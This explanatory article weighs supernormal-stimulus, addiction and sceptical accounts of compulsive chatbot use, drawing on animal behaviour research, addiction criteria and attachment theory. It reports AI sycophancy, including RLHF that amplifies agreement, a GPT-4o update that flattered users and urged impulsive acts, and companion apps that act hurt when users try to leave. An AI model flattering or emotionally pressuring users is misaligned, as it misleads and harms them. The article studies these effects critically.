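# Are validating chatbots supernormal stimuli? Theories and evidence on compulsive chatbot use

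## Background: exaggerated signals in animals and the vocabulary of addiction

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated signal that draws a stronger response than the natural signal the response evolved for. The term comes from twentieth-century research on animals, especially birds that preferred large dummy eggs to their own. Writing in The Scientist, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied it to sugary drinks and television, and some writers now apply it to chatbots. Chatbots answer within seconds at any hour, and many tend to validate users, meaning that they affirm users' feelings, opinions or actions.

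There are three rival accounts of why some people use chatbots far more than they intend to. According to the first, the validating reply is a supernormal social stimulus. According to the second, heavy use is a behavioural addiction, kept going by instant, unpredictable rewards. A behavioural addiction is a disorder in which a person continues an activity despite impaired control and significant harm. Sceptics of both accounts think these are alarming names for ordinary use, coping or attachment. Companies design companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, for an ongoing personal relationship with the user. They design general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many tasks, though some people also confide in them.

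"Supernormal stimulus" and "addiction" have stricter meanings in the fields they come from than in everyday speech, and most of the disagreement about chatbots depends on those meanings.

### Key stimuli

In the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz and his Dutch colleague Niko Tinbergen argued that only a few features of a situation trigger an animal's inborn behaviour. Lorenz called such a feature a "key stimulus". In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) preferred "sign stimulus" and collected the evidence.

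Much of it came from the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In spring the male's belly turns red, and he drives other males out of his territory. Tinbergen lowered models into more than 20 occupied territories. Crude lumps with a red underside drew far fiercer attacks than lifelike models without red. A model with a red back was much less effective than one with a red belly, so the position of the red mattered too. The ornithologist David Lack found something similar in English robins. A robin holding a territory attacked a bare tuft of red feathers but ignored a stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown.

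The effects of key stimuli add together. A male grayling butterfly chases a passing female more readily if she is dark, close and fluttering, and Tinbergen could make up for a model's weakness in one respect by improving any other. The animal's internal state also adds to the response. Tinbergen cites a captive robin that mated with a dead companion, and a hand-reared corncrake that tried to mate with a human hand. An animal may therefore respond vigorously to a poor imitation mainly because it is deprived. To separate the effect of the imitation from that of deprivation, an experimenter has to compare the imitation with the natural object, using animals in the same condition.

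### The gull chick and the banded rod

A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck published experiments in which they showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered model heads. The most effective object they found barely resembled a gull. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes it as a thin, pointed red rod with three white bands near the tip.

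Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on this result. Ross-Smith did, with the closely related lesser black-backed gull on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. The 31 chicks in the main experiment had hatched in an incubator, were about a day old on average, and had never seen a parent. Ross-Smith showed each chick three objects in random order and counted its pecks over 30 seconds. The banded rod drew an average of 21.7 pecks, compared with 17.1 for a painted card model of an adult head in profile and 16.2 for one of the head seen from below. The rod drew about a quarter more pecks than the profile model, but the experiment did not compare it with a live parent.

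Tinbergen and Perdeck included the view from below to test their guess that a chick crouching under its parent sees the bill as a narrow shape with a long red mark, which a thin red rod would exaggerate. If they were right, the model of the underside should have done better than the profile, but it did not.

Ross-Smith then took the ordinary model head and added the rod's features one at a time, with 22 other chicks:

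| Object | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and a yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes over the red spot | 17.1 |
| Banded rod | 20.9 |

The four separate gains sum to almost exactly the gap between the head and the rod, which fits Tinbergen's idea that key stimuli add up. Most of the total gain came from the white stripes, which no gull has on its bill. The stripes were also the only one of the four added features to produce a gain too large to put down to chance.

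The effect did not always appear. When Ross-Smith reversed the approach and used models with three of the four features, the ordinary head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chicks in that series pecked hard at every model, so the rod may have had little room to draw more pecks.

It is also unclear what the rod exaggerates. Ross-Smith cites work from 1981 by Michael Conover and Don Miller, who noticed that chicks peeped at model heads but stayed nearly silent in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously, and concluded that the chicks took the rods for food. If so, the rod exaggerates a worm rather than a parent. Ross-Smith found some support for this, since chicks also preferred food items that were striped, red or thin, but could not rule out that the preference is an accidental by-product of the chick's nervous system. Sixty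 years on, biologists could measure the response to this textbook supernormal stimulus and name the features that drove it, but could not say for certain which natural object those features represented.

### What Carel ten Cate found in the data

Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, where Tinbergen had worked, acquired Tinbergen's original data sheets and models. His former doctoral student Machteld (2013) recounts that ten Cate noticed the sheets did not match the published accounts of the red spot research. In the experiment on patch colour, which textbooks cite as proof that chicks prefer red, the chicks had pecked more at a black patch.

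Tinbergen later attributed this to a mistake in procedure. He had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, so he adjusted the figures to correct for it. In later publications he described an experiment he had never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often. An essay by ten Cate traces how successive retellings moved further from the data.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, it did not come first. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the order of the rest stayed the same. Tinbergen's hunch was right and his reporting was not. The affair concerns the red patch on a card head and leaves the banded rod untouched, but it also turned up something useful: the extra showings alone had cut the chicks'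 interest in the model they would otherwise have liked best.

### Oversized eggs

Gulls and oystercatchers roll stray eggs back into the nest and sit on them, including some that look unlike their own. Tinbergen reports that shape mattered a good deal to herring gulls, but they accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well. Red was the exception; a gull given a red wooden egg of normal shape repeatedly began to sit down, then got up and pecked at it.

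Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends took this much further. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he made about two hundred dummies, including square, glass and giant ones, and had his students swap them for real eggs in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The birds cared little about colour or speckles. They did not retrieve flat eggs and had little interest in square ones, but they worked hard to retrieve a big dummy with rounded corners. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, describes the method that Baerends and Rudolf Drent developed over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, in which they offered a bird two dummies at a time and recorded its choice.

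In his 1951 book *The Study of Instinct*, Tinbergen described giving oystercatchers a choice of three eggs: one of the normal size for their species, one the size of a herring gull's egg, and one twice as long as the gull's. The birds usually chose the largest, which an oystercatcher can hardly cover.

Tinbergen had reservations about choice tests, though, and they apply to other animals as well as birds. An animal often responds to whichever dummy it sees first. One object can also trigger a response that the animal then directs at another. When he surrounded female grayling butterflies with normal males and males without scent organs, the females mated with both kinds equally often. When he presented the males in turn, the normal ones were markedly more successful. A choice test can therefore give a different result from a test of how strongly an animal responds to each object alone.

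### Peak shift

Peak shift is one mechanism that can produce such preferences. After learning to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, an animal responds most to a stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one even more than the rewarded one does. Suppose a chick finds food behind an orange door and nothing behind a yellow one. If it is then shown doors in other colours, it may prefer one redder than the orange. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones (2007) studied the effect in poultry chicks, using rewarded and unrewarded colours.

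A small calculation shows where the shift comes from. Put the rewarded colour at 0 on a scale and the unrewarded colour at −1. Reward leaves a tendency to respond that is strongest at 0 and falls away on both sides in a bell shape, with a standard deviation of 1. The lack of reward leaves a tendency to hold back, a bell of the same width centred on −1. Let it be half as strong. The net response at any point x is the first bell minus the second:

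R(x) = exp(−x²/2) − ½ exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

The slope is zero at the maximum, which gives x = ½(x + 1) exp(−x − ½). The solution at the peak is about 0.29. The chick responds most to a stimulus at 0.29, even though it has never met that stimulus.

| Position | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
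| 0.29 (peak) | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

A colour slightly further from the unrewarded one is almost as high on the first bell, which is flat near its top, but a good deal lower on the second. The gain over the rewarded colour is only about 6 per cent and has gone by 0.6, and at 2 the chick has nearly stopped responding. A stronger second bell moves the peak further out, to about 0.54 when the two bells are equally strong. The response still falls beyond that peak, so a supernormal effect does not mean that a more exaggerated signal always draws a stronger response.

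The gull chicks showed a similar pattern. Ross-Smith offered 54 of them banded rods in seven thicknesses. A 1 mm rod drew 13.3 pecks in 30 seconds, 3 mm and 4.5 mm rods each drew 18.6, and a 12 mm rod drew 15.7. The curve shows that inborn preferences have limits too, but it isn't evidence of peak shift, because the chicks had not been trained with rewarded and unrewarded rods.

Ethologists have usually kept the word "supernormal" for inborn preferences and left peak shift, which is learned, to experimental psychologists. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed both literatures and found no difference in principle between them. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, by the same two researchers, observes that most changes to a familiar stimulus weaken the response and only certain ones strengthen it. In principle, then, a person could learn an appetite for extreme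 agreement from a history in which agreement went with warmth and disagreement with rejection.

### Four checks

The animal work suggests what anyone who calls something a supernormal stimulus ought to be able to show.

1. There is an identifiable feature that triggers the response, and an experimenter can vary it while holding the rest constant, as Ross-Smith did with the stripes.
2. The response is stronger than the response to the natural object, in comparable individuals in a comparable state.
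3. The response grows when the feature goes beyond its natural range. It may fall again later, but it has to rise past the natural value first.
4. The response carries a cost to the responder.

Popularity meets none of these conditions. Many things hold people's attention for hours because they are useful or new, or because nothing better is available. The corncrake that courted a hand shows the need to rule out the last explanation.

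Biologists can call a stimulus supernormal without meeting the fourth check, that responding to it harms the animal. Sometimes the harm is obvious. A cuckoo chick's large, colourful gape and intense begging can win more care from its foster parents than their own chicks do, and the foster parents raise no offspring of their own from the effort. But a chick that pecks at a rod for half a minute loses almost nothing, and an exaggerated preference can even be beneficial. Male bowerbirds decorate the structures they build for courtship with objects in the colours of the birds' food, and Ross-Smith notes that females drawn to the best of these structures may end up with fitter mates. People who call chatbots supernormal stimuli usually mean it as a warning, which requires evidence of harm as well as evidence for the first three checks.

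### Wanting, liking and the signs of addiction

Counting a chick's pecks does not show whether it enjoys pecking. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives, and one can change without the other. In experiments published in 1989 with Isabel Venier, they destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in certain regions of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate on their own, but when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, they still made the facial movements that go with a pleasant taste. Berridge and Robinson later proposed that the reverse happens in drug addiction, where wanting grows with repeated use while liking stays level or fades. In chatbot research, minutes of use and urges to open the app are evidence about wanting, while ratings of enjoyment are evidence about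 liking. A study must measure both to show a gap between them.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, like the chicks' declining interest in the red-patched model that ten Cate and his students showed too often. People easily confuse it with tolerance, which means needing more of a substance or activity to get the same effect. The evidence for tolerance is a rising dose. Someone who finds a chatbot less exciting after a month and uses it less has habituated. If they instead double their hours to get the old feeling back, they may have developed tolerance, although hours can also rise because a person has found more uses for the chatbot.

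Withdrawal is distress or physical symptoms that appear when use stops and pass with time or renewed use. Missing something is not enough to count as withdrawal. People also feel separation distress, the sadness or longing that follows the end of contact with an attachment figure, about friends, partners and pets, and this is not diagnosed as addiction. Compulsive use is use that continues despite the person's own intention to stop or cut down. Heavy use is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

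Two sets of criteria combine these signs. In 2005 the British psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed that every addiction, chemical or behavioural, has the same six components. The activity dominates the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour (salience). It changes their mood, giving them a buzz or an escape (mood modification). The person develops tolerance and experiences withdrawal. The activity causes conflict with other people, with work or within the person, who may want to stop but carry on. After a period of control, the person returns to the old pattern (relapse). Griffiths counts an activity as an addiction only if it has all six components.

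Many questionnaires on technology use give each component one item and add up the answers, which is a looser test than Griffiths proposed. The six components are also not equally good signs of addiction. John Charlton and Ian Danforth surveyed players of an online role-playing game in 2007 and found that thinking about the game a great deal, getting a buzz from it and playing for longer went with keen engagement as well as with addiction. Conflict, withdrawal and relapse distinguished the players in trouble more clearly. A score based mostly on preoccupation and mood can therefore reflect enthusiasm rather than addiction.

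The second set comes from the World Health Organization, which included gaming disorder in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), in effect since 2022. The core features are impaired control over gaming, increasing priority given to gaming until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continued or escalating gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause significant distress or significant impairment in personal, family, social, educational or occupational life, and it normally has to be evident for at least twelve months. The core features do not include tolerance or withdrawal, and the diagnosis does not require a minimum number of hours of gaming.

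ICD-11 has no category for chatbot use, so researchers who want one adapt its three criteria for gaming disorder. A person who talks to a companion app for four hours every evening, enjoys it, skips it without trouble when friends visit and keeps up at work meets none of them. A student who has deleted the same app five times, reinstalled it the same night each time and is failing a course because of it may meet all three.

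## The view that validating chatbots are supernormal social stimuli

### Barrett's extension to people

In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), Barrett argued that human instincts for food, sex and territory evolved for life on the savannah and have not kept pace with modern life. Animals seldom meet a supernormal stimulus unless an experimenter builds one, but people make their own. Barrett's examples include French fries, pornography and tirades against enemies.

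Barrett's account of cuteness is the most precise. In Rorotoko's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), a short piece on the book, she lists the features that make something cute, including a large head on a small body, big eyes and a small nose. Early teddy bears had a low forehead and a long snout, like real bears. Over the following century, the forehead grew and the snout shrank. When researchers let children choose, six- to eight-year-olds picked a babyish bear three times as often as one with adult features, while four-year-olds preferred the adult-featured bear by almost two and a half to one. Barrett argues that a small child gains nothing by attaching itself to another baby, while older children already play at looking after one.

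Researchers can measure a teddy bear's forehead, and the preference for babyish bears appeared at an age that fits Barrett's explanation. But the children chose between two toys, so the experiment cannot show that a toy attracts them more than a baby does. Barrett's animal examples have a similar gap. She writes that male sticklebacks ignored a real rival to fight a model with a brighter belly, but the red-belly experiments Tinbergen reported in 1948 compared models with other models.

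Her closest example to a chatbot is the television sitcom, whose laugh track can give some of the pleasure of friends dropping by. According to Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010), she accepts that some supernormal stimuli cause no problems, and she wants governments to limit mainly those that threaten public health.

One objection is that almost anything popular could go on her list. Evolutionary explanations of how people react to AI are just as flexible. *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch* (Lim, Yong and Tan, 2025) describes a "hijacked" mismatch, in which people favour a novel stimulus over the one that an instinct evolved to handle, and applies the idea to AI-generated images of attractive people. It also predicts that people will distrust humanlike AI, because they may see it as a stranger from outside their group. If the same reasoning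 can explain both attraction and suspicion, anyone who uses it has to say in advance which will occur and in whom, and also measure how people respond to the natural stimulus.

### Mishra's application to chatbots

Punya Mishra, an education researcher, extended the argument to chatbots in March 2025, calling them "perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet created". He argued that they amplify the most appealing parts of human company (unconditional positive regard, endless patience and perfect attentiveness) and leave out the friction of real relationships. A week later, in *Irresistible by Design*, he placed social media between television and chatbots because it supplies approval faster, more often and in countable form. He accepted that some users are more susceptible than others and that some would benefit.

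Mishra and Warr (2025), in *Engineered for Attachment*, go further and describe the emotional pull as the product. They point to a Wall Street Journal report that Meta loosened the limits on its chatbots after Mark Zuckerberg complained that they were boring compared with competitors' products. Such reports are evidence of what companies want, but they don't show whether users respond more strongly to the resulting chatbots than to people.

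Mishra's most distinctive point is that a chatbot's replies change with the user, whereas a plaster egg is the same for every bird that sits on it. In most products the model stays fixed during a conversation, and its replies adapt because the software feeds it earlier messages and any saved memories. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, tested how such material affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts or good advice warrant. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Personal conversation also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different user profile, so some of the increase did not come from tailoring replies to the individual.

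Some participants interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions became better at validating them over time, and one turned to hers more often because she could count on it to agree. Mishra's argument depends on validation leading to more use in this way, but a few recollections can't establish how common that is.

A harder problem is that validation covers several different responses, unlike a single feature such as a red spot. Suppose a user is furious with her sister and plans to skip the sister's wedding. A chatbot can acknowledge the anger, agree that the sister behaved badly, or endorse the plan. All three count as validation, but a good friend might offer only the first.

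Researchers can score at least part of this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately recorded whether the user's claim deserved support. In the first round of checks, their automated grader agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 items. But the scale measures agreement and captures little of a reply's warmth or attentiveness, which may matter as much. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships, describes an experiment in which people discussed a source of stress with a chatbot. Their stress fell most when the chatbot combined validation with a disclosure about itself, and less when it did only one of these.

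### De Freitas and "hyper attachment objects"

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School reaches a similar conclusion from attachment theory, which describes how people seek safety and comfort from particular others. People usually stay close to an attachment figure, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to explore the world. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that users of companion apps show all four markers of attachment, with the weakest evidence for the last. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because he thinks their combination of features makes people attach to them especially strongly. He does not use the word "supernormal", but his argument has the same form.

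He compares companions with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features. Companions have all seven.

| Feature | Meaning | Other targets that strongly show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | Responds to what the person does | Pets, people |
| Empathetic | Appears to understand and respond to emotions | People |
| Available | The person can reach it reliably, on demand | Objects, pets |
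| Sentient | Seems to have an inner life | Celebrities, pets, people |
| Validating | Tends to affirm feelings or perspective | People |
| Non-judgmental | Unlikely to criticise or reject | Pets |
| Elicits caregiving | Makes the person want to protect or comfort it | Pets, people |

These are De Freitas's judgements about typical cases, and he also allows for features that a target shows only partly or inconsistently. Caregiving is on the list partly because some companions act hurt when a user tries to leave. In the table, companions differ from people most clearly in being always available and in not judging. People also validate, and although De Freitas argues in the text that companions do so more reliably, the table doesn't show how much more, which a claim of exaggeration depends on.

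De Freitas reports a study in which Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. ChatGPT also validates its users, so validation alone probably does not explain the closeness that Replika users report, although people who choose a companion app may differ from other people to begin with. De Freitas also reports that daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion, which counts against the view, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* explains that the view does not imply that every user becomes addicted or that attachment is harmful.

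The idea of a supernormal stimulus is harder to apply to attachment than to gull chicks pecking at a red spot on a piece of card, because the value of approval to a person depends on who gives it. Praise from a demanding teacher means more than praise from a salesman. People also learn what approval looks like, so someone whose friends show affection by teasing may find constant agreement insincere.

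A supernormal effect can be learned, since peak shift produces one through training. Barrett herself writes that people get pleasure from whatever they have become used to getting pleasure from. But if the effect is learned, it should vary with a person's history, and a theory based on a fixed human instinct gives no reason to expect that.

A more serious objection is that approval may count only when it comes from someone who could have withheld it, in which case a machine that approves of everyone should have little effect. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* offers a partial answer with the idea of "dual consciousness", in which users know that a chatbot cannot care about them but still feel connected to it. One Replika user knew "in the back of my head" that the companion was an AI and said it still made them happy. Knowing that a chatbot cannot care does not always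 stop users from feeling connected to it, but it might weaken the feeling.

### How training could do the exaggerating

Mishra and Warr blame deliberate design. Ordinary training could produce exaggerated validation even if nobody intended it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, then train it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the developers' reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One common signal comes from people who compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new replies automatically. Developers call this method reinforcement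 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A rater usually judges a short exchange on the spot and never learns how the user is doing a month later. The rater may therefore prefer a flattering reply that leads to a bad decision.

The raters' preference for agreement need not be strong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined 18,060 pairs of replies in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built from the choices of paid raters. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent; the rest were ties. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 58.8 per cent of the time. Reward models are commonly trained on the assumption that the probability of a reply being preferred is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is its score minus the other reply's score. A rate of 58.8 per cent implies d ≈ 0.35.

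In the standard version of RLHF, a penalty with weight β discourages the model from moving far from its earlier behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the more agreeable reply by exp(d/β). Take two replies that differ only in agreeableness and start out equally likely:

| Penalty weight β | Share of agreeable replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
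| 0.1 | 97% |

When the penalty is light, a mild preference among raters is enough to make the model behave that way almost every time. Real replies differ in many other ways, and a reward for accuracy can offset the one for agreement, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate its size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how comparisons produce a biased reward, which then amplifies the behaviour, and describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational.

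There is also direct evidence that chatbots validate users more than people do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which 11 models protected the user's self-image more often than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48 per cent of cases, the models sided with whichever party to a moral conflict the user was. This gives the theory a measured human baseline for the amount of validation, but it still needs one for how strongly people respond to it.

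However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreeable replies was often strongest when the user was right, so the raters were not simply rewarding flattery. The preference also varied with who did the rating. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply had a net advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they prefer. It had a net disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries that researchers designed to capture diverse values. The difference is worrying because Chatbot Arena is closer to the feedback a company gets from its customers.

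Human ratings may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites earlier work that found it in models before any preference training, although a later test did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of selection for pleasing replies is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

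The new model flattered people, but OpenAI was more concerned that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's tests before release had mostly looked good, and people seemed to like the model in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' reactions.

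In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, four OpenAI employees said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A few days later, it said the release had been "the wrong call" and that it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over behaviour problems, even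 when user trials looked good.

Users returned more often to a more validating model, which is important for the supernormal view because it is evidence of wanting from ordinary use. But the update changed several things at once, including the model's tendency to prolong conversations, and the employees gave no figures. The trial also compared one chatbot with another, so it has the same gap as the teddy bear experiment. OpenAI described sycophantic conversations as uncomfortable and unsettling, so the appeal may fade or reverse when the flattery becomes too obvious.

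Some users remained devoted to GPT-4o long after the update was gone. When OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from people who found its successor cold. OpenAI said 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, perhaps 100,000 people. If the model was a supernormal stimulus, its effect lasted for very few of the people who had tried it.

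### Results that would count against the view

The most testable version of the theory concerns reassurance. People with obsessive–compulsive disorder often ask a relative the same question repeatedly, such as whether the door is locked. The relative eventually tires of answering, but a chatbot will continue. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) proposes that a chatbot's reassurance counts as supernormal only if it is more extreme than a person's on four properties: how quickly it comes, how certain it sounds, how closely it fits the particular fear, and how many times the patient can get it. Researchers can measure each of these, for instance by timing replies or counting hedges.

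They have no data yet, but they state what would prove them wrong. They expect the urge to seek certainty to return sooner after reassurance from a chatbot than after matching reassurance from a person. They also propose an experiment that varies properties such as the certainty and speed of answers while delivering every answer through the same channel. If greater certainty or speed makes no difference, exaggeration does not drive the effect.

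The same approach would work for validation. Researchers could vary a chatbot's replies from less agreeable than a typical friend to far more agreeable, and record how often people return. If visits peak at or below the friend's level, the validation is not supernormal. Researchers could also have an attentive human reply to equally lonely people at the same speed and during the same hours as the chatbot. If people respond at least as strongly to the human, the chatbot's advantage is its availability. A defender could answer that constant availability is itself the exaggerated signal. That is a reasonable but different theory, and it predicts that people would return to a blunt chatbot as often as to a flattering one.

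## The view that compulsive chatbot use is a behavioural addiction

Chatbots might also keep people coming back through the timing and pattern of their rewards, even if no single reply is exaggerated. Most versions of the addiction view rely on this reinforcement argument. A user sends a message and gets a satisfying reply within seconds, which makes the next message more likely. After thousands of repetitions the habit is hard to break, and some people continue after deciding to stop.

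Writers differ in how literally they mean "addiction". *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, 2025) uses the word for a tendency towards dependent behaviour and leaves formal diagnostic criteria aside. *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis*, a 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times, compares AI companies to drug cartels but considers it far too early to add a diagnosis. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon of the University of British Columbia are more confident. Their research suggests that chatbots fuel addiction by granting almost any request at once, according to UBC Science's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026).

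In Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), the researcher Bernd Stahl writes that a significant amount of data links heavy use to neural patterns associated with addiction. In *Big tech, the state, or you?* (2026), however, Stahl, Ali and colleagues call the evidence for addictive properties preliminary.

### Reward schedules and persistence

Psychologists call a consequence reinforcing if it makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which actions are rewarded. In the 1930s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner was running low on food pellets for his rats, so he stopped rewarding every press of the lever. He rewarded at most one press a minute, and the rats kept pressing. He and Charles Ferster later recorded pigeons pecking a disc for grain under many schedules, and published the results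 in 1957 as *Schedules of Reinforcement*.

On a continuous schedule, a pigeon gets grain for every peck. On a fixed-ratio schedule, grain comes after a set number of pecks, such as fifty. The pigeon typically pauses after eating and then pecks quickly until the next delivery. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of pecks needed changes unpredictably around an average. Any peck might bring grain, and the pigeon pecks fast with hardly a pause.

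The schedules also differ in how long animals keep responding after the grain stops. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on teaching methods for autistic people, summarises the classic findings that animals learn quickly when every action is rewarded, but also give up quickly when the rewards end. Variable-ratio schedules produce faster and steadier responding that lasts much longer without reward. Psychologists call this extra persistence the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, reports it in many species and under a wide range of conditions.

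*Affective–associative two-process theory* outlines one explanation, which is that an animal has to miss a certain number of expected rewards before it can tell that anything has changed. To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose an animal gives up once its run of failures would have had less than a 1 per cent chance under the old schedule. If each try used to be rewarded with probability p, the animal stops after n failures, where n is the smallest number for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.01. An animal that used to be rewarded on one try in ten would stop after 44 failures, and one that was rewarded every time would stop after the first.

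Other explanations don't depend on the animal tracking odds. According to frustration theory, animals on a partial schedule have learned to keep going while frustrated. According to sequential theory, they have learned that a string of failures often comes before a success.

People apply this effect to gambling because players carry on through long losing streaks, but the slot machine is a less settled example than its popularity in writing about technology suggests. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, a study of persistence on a slot machine game, cites earlier researchers who considered the evidence for partial reinforcement in gambling sparse. Those researchers did find that frequent gamblers took longer than recreational ones to stop responding when rewards ended, but that could be a result of years of gambling or a trait that led people to gamble in the first place. *Reinforcement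 Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* also notes that most tests of the effect used animals.

### Dopamine and uncertain rewards

The other scientific support for the slot-machine comparison is an experiment that Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz published in 2003. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* (Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2008) describes the procedure. The researchers showed two macaque monkeys one of five pictures on a screen, each signalling a different chance (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent) of getting a drop of fruit juice two seconds later. Meanwhile, they recorded the activity of single neurons that release dopamine, which Berridge and Robinson connected with wanting.

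Most of the neurons fired briefly when a picture appeared, and more strongly when juice was more likely. At least a third also showed slower activity that built up during the two-second wait. This activity was strongest when the chance of juice was 50 per cent, and weaker when juice was more or less likely than that. In a further test, the monkeys always got juice, but each picture signalled an even chance of a larger or a smaller drop. The slow activity was stronger when the two drops differed more in size.

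People who liken chatbots to slot machines rely on the slow activity. The brief burst counts against their comparison, because it was strongest for the picture that guaranteed juice, and the monkeys' anticipatory licking also increased with the probability of juice. The monkeys also had no choice to make, so the experiment cannot show that they would have preferred a gamble to guaranteed juice.

Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, doubt that the slow activity represents uncertainty. On the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. At rest these neurons fire only two to four times a second. Their firing can rise about 270 per cent above that rate when a reward is better than expected, but it falls only about 55 per cent below it when a reward is worse than expected.

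Take a reward worth 1 that arrives with probability p. An animal that has learned the odds expects p. If the reward comes, the error is 1 − p, and if it doesn't, the error is −p. Over many trials these errors average out to zero. But suppose the disappointments show up in the firing at only a fraction d of their true size. The average is then

p(1 − p) − d(1 − p)p = (1 − d) × p(1 − p)

This is proportional to the variance of the reward, which is largest when p is 0.5. Over repeated trials, learning also shifts the errors to earlier points in the trial. An average over many trials can therefore show a smooth rise during the wait, even if no single trial contains one. On this reading, the firing follows uncertainty only because of how neurons encode surprises and how researchers average the trials.

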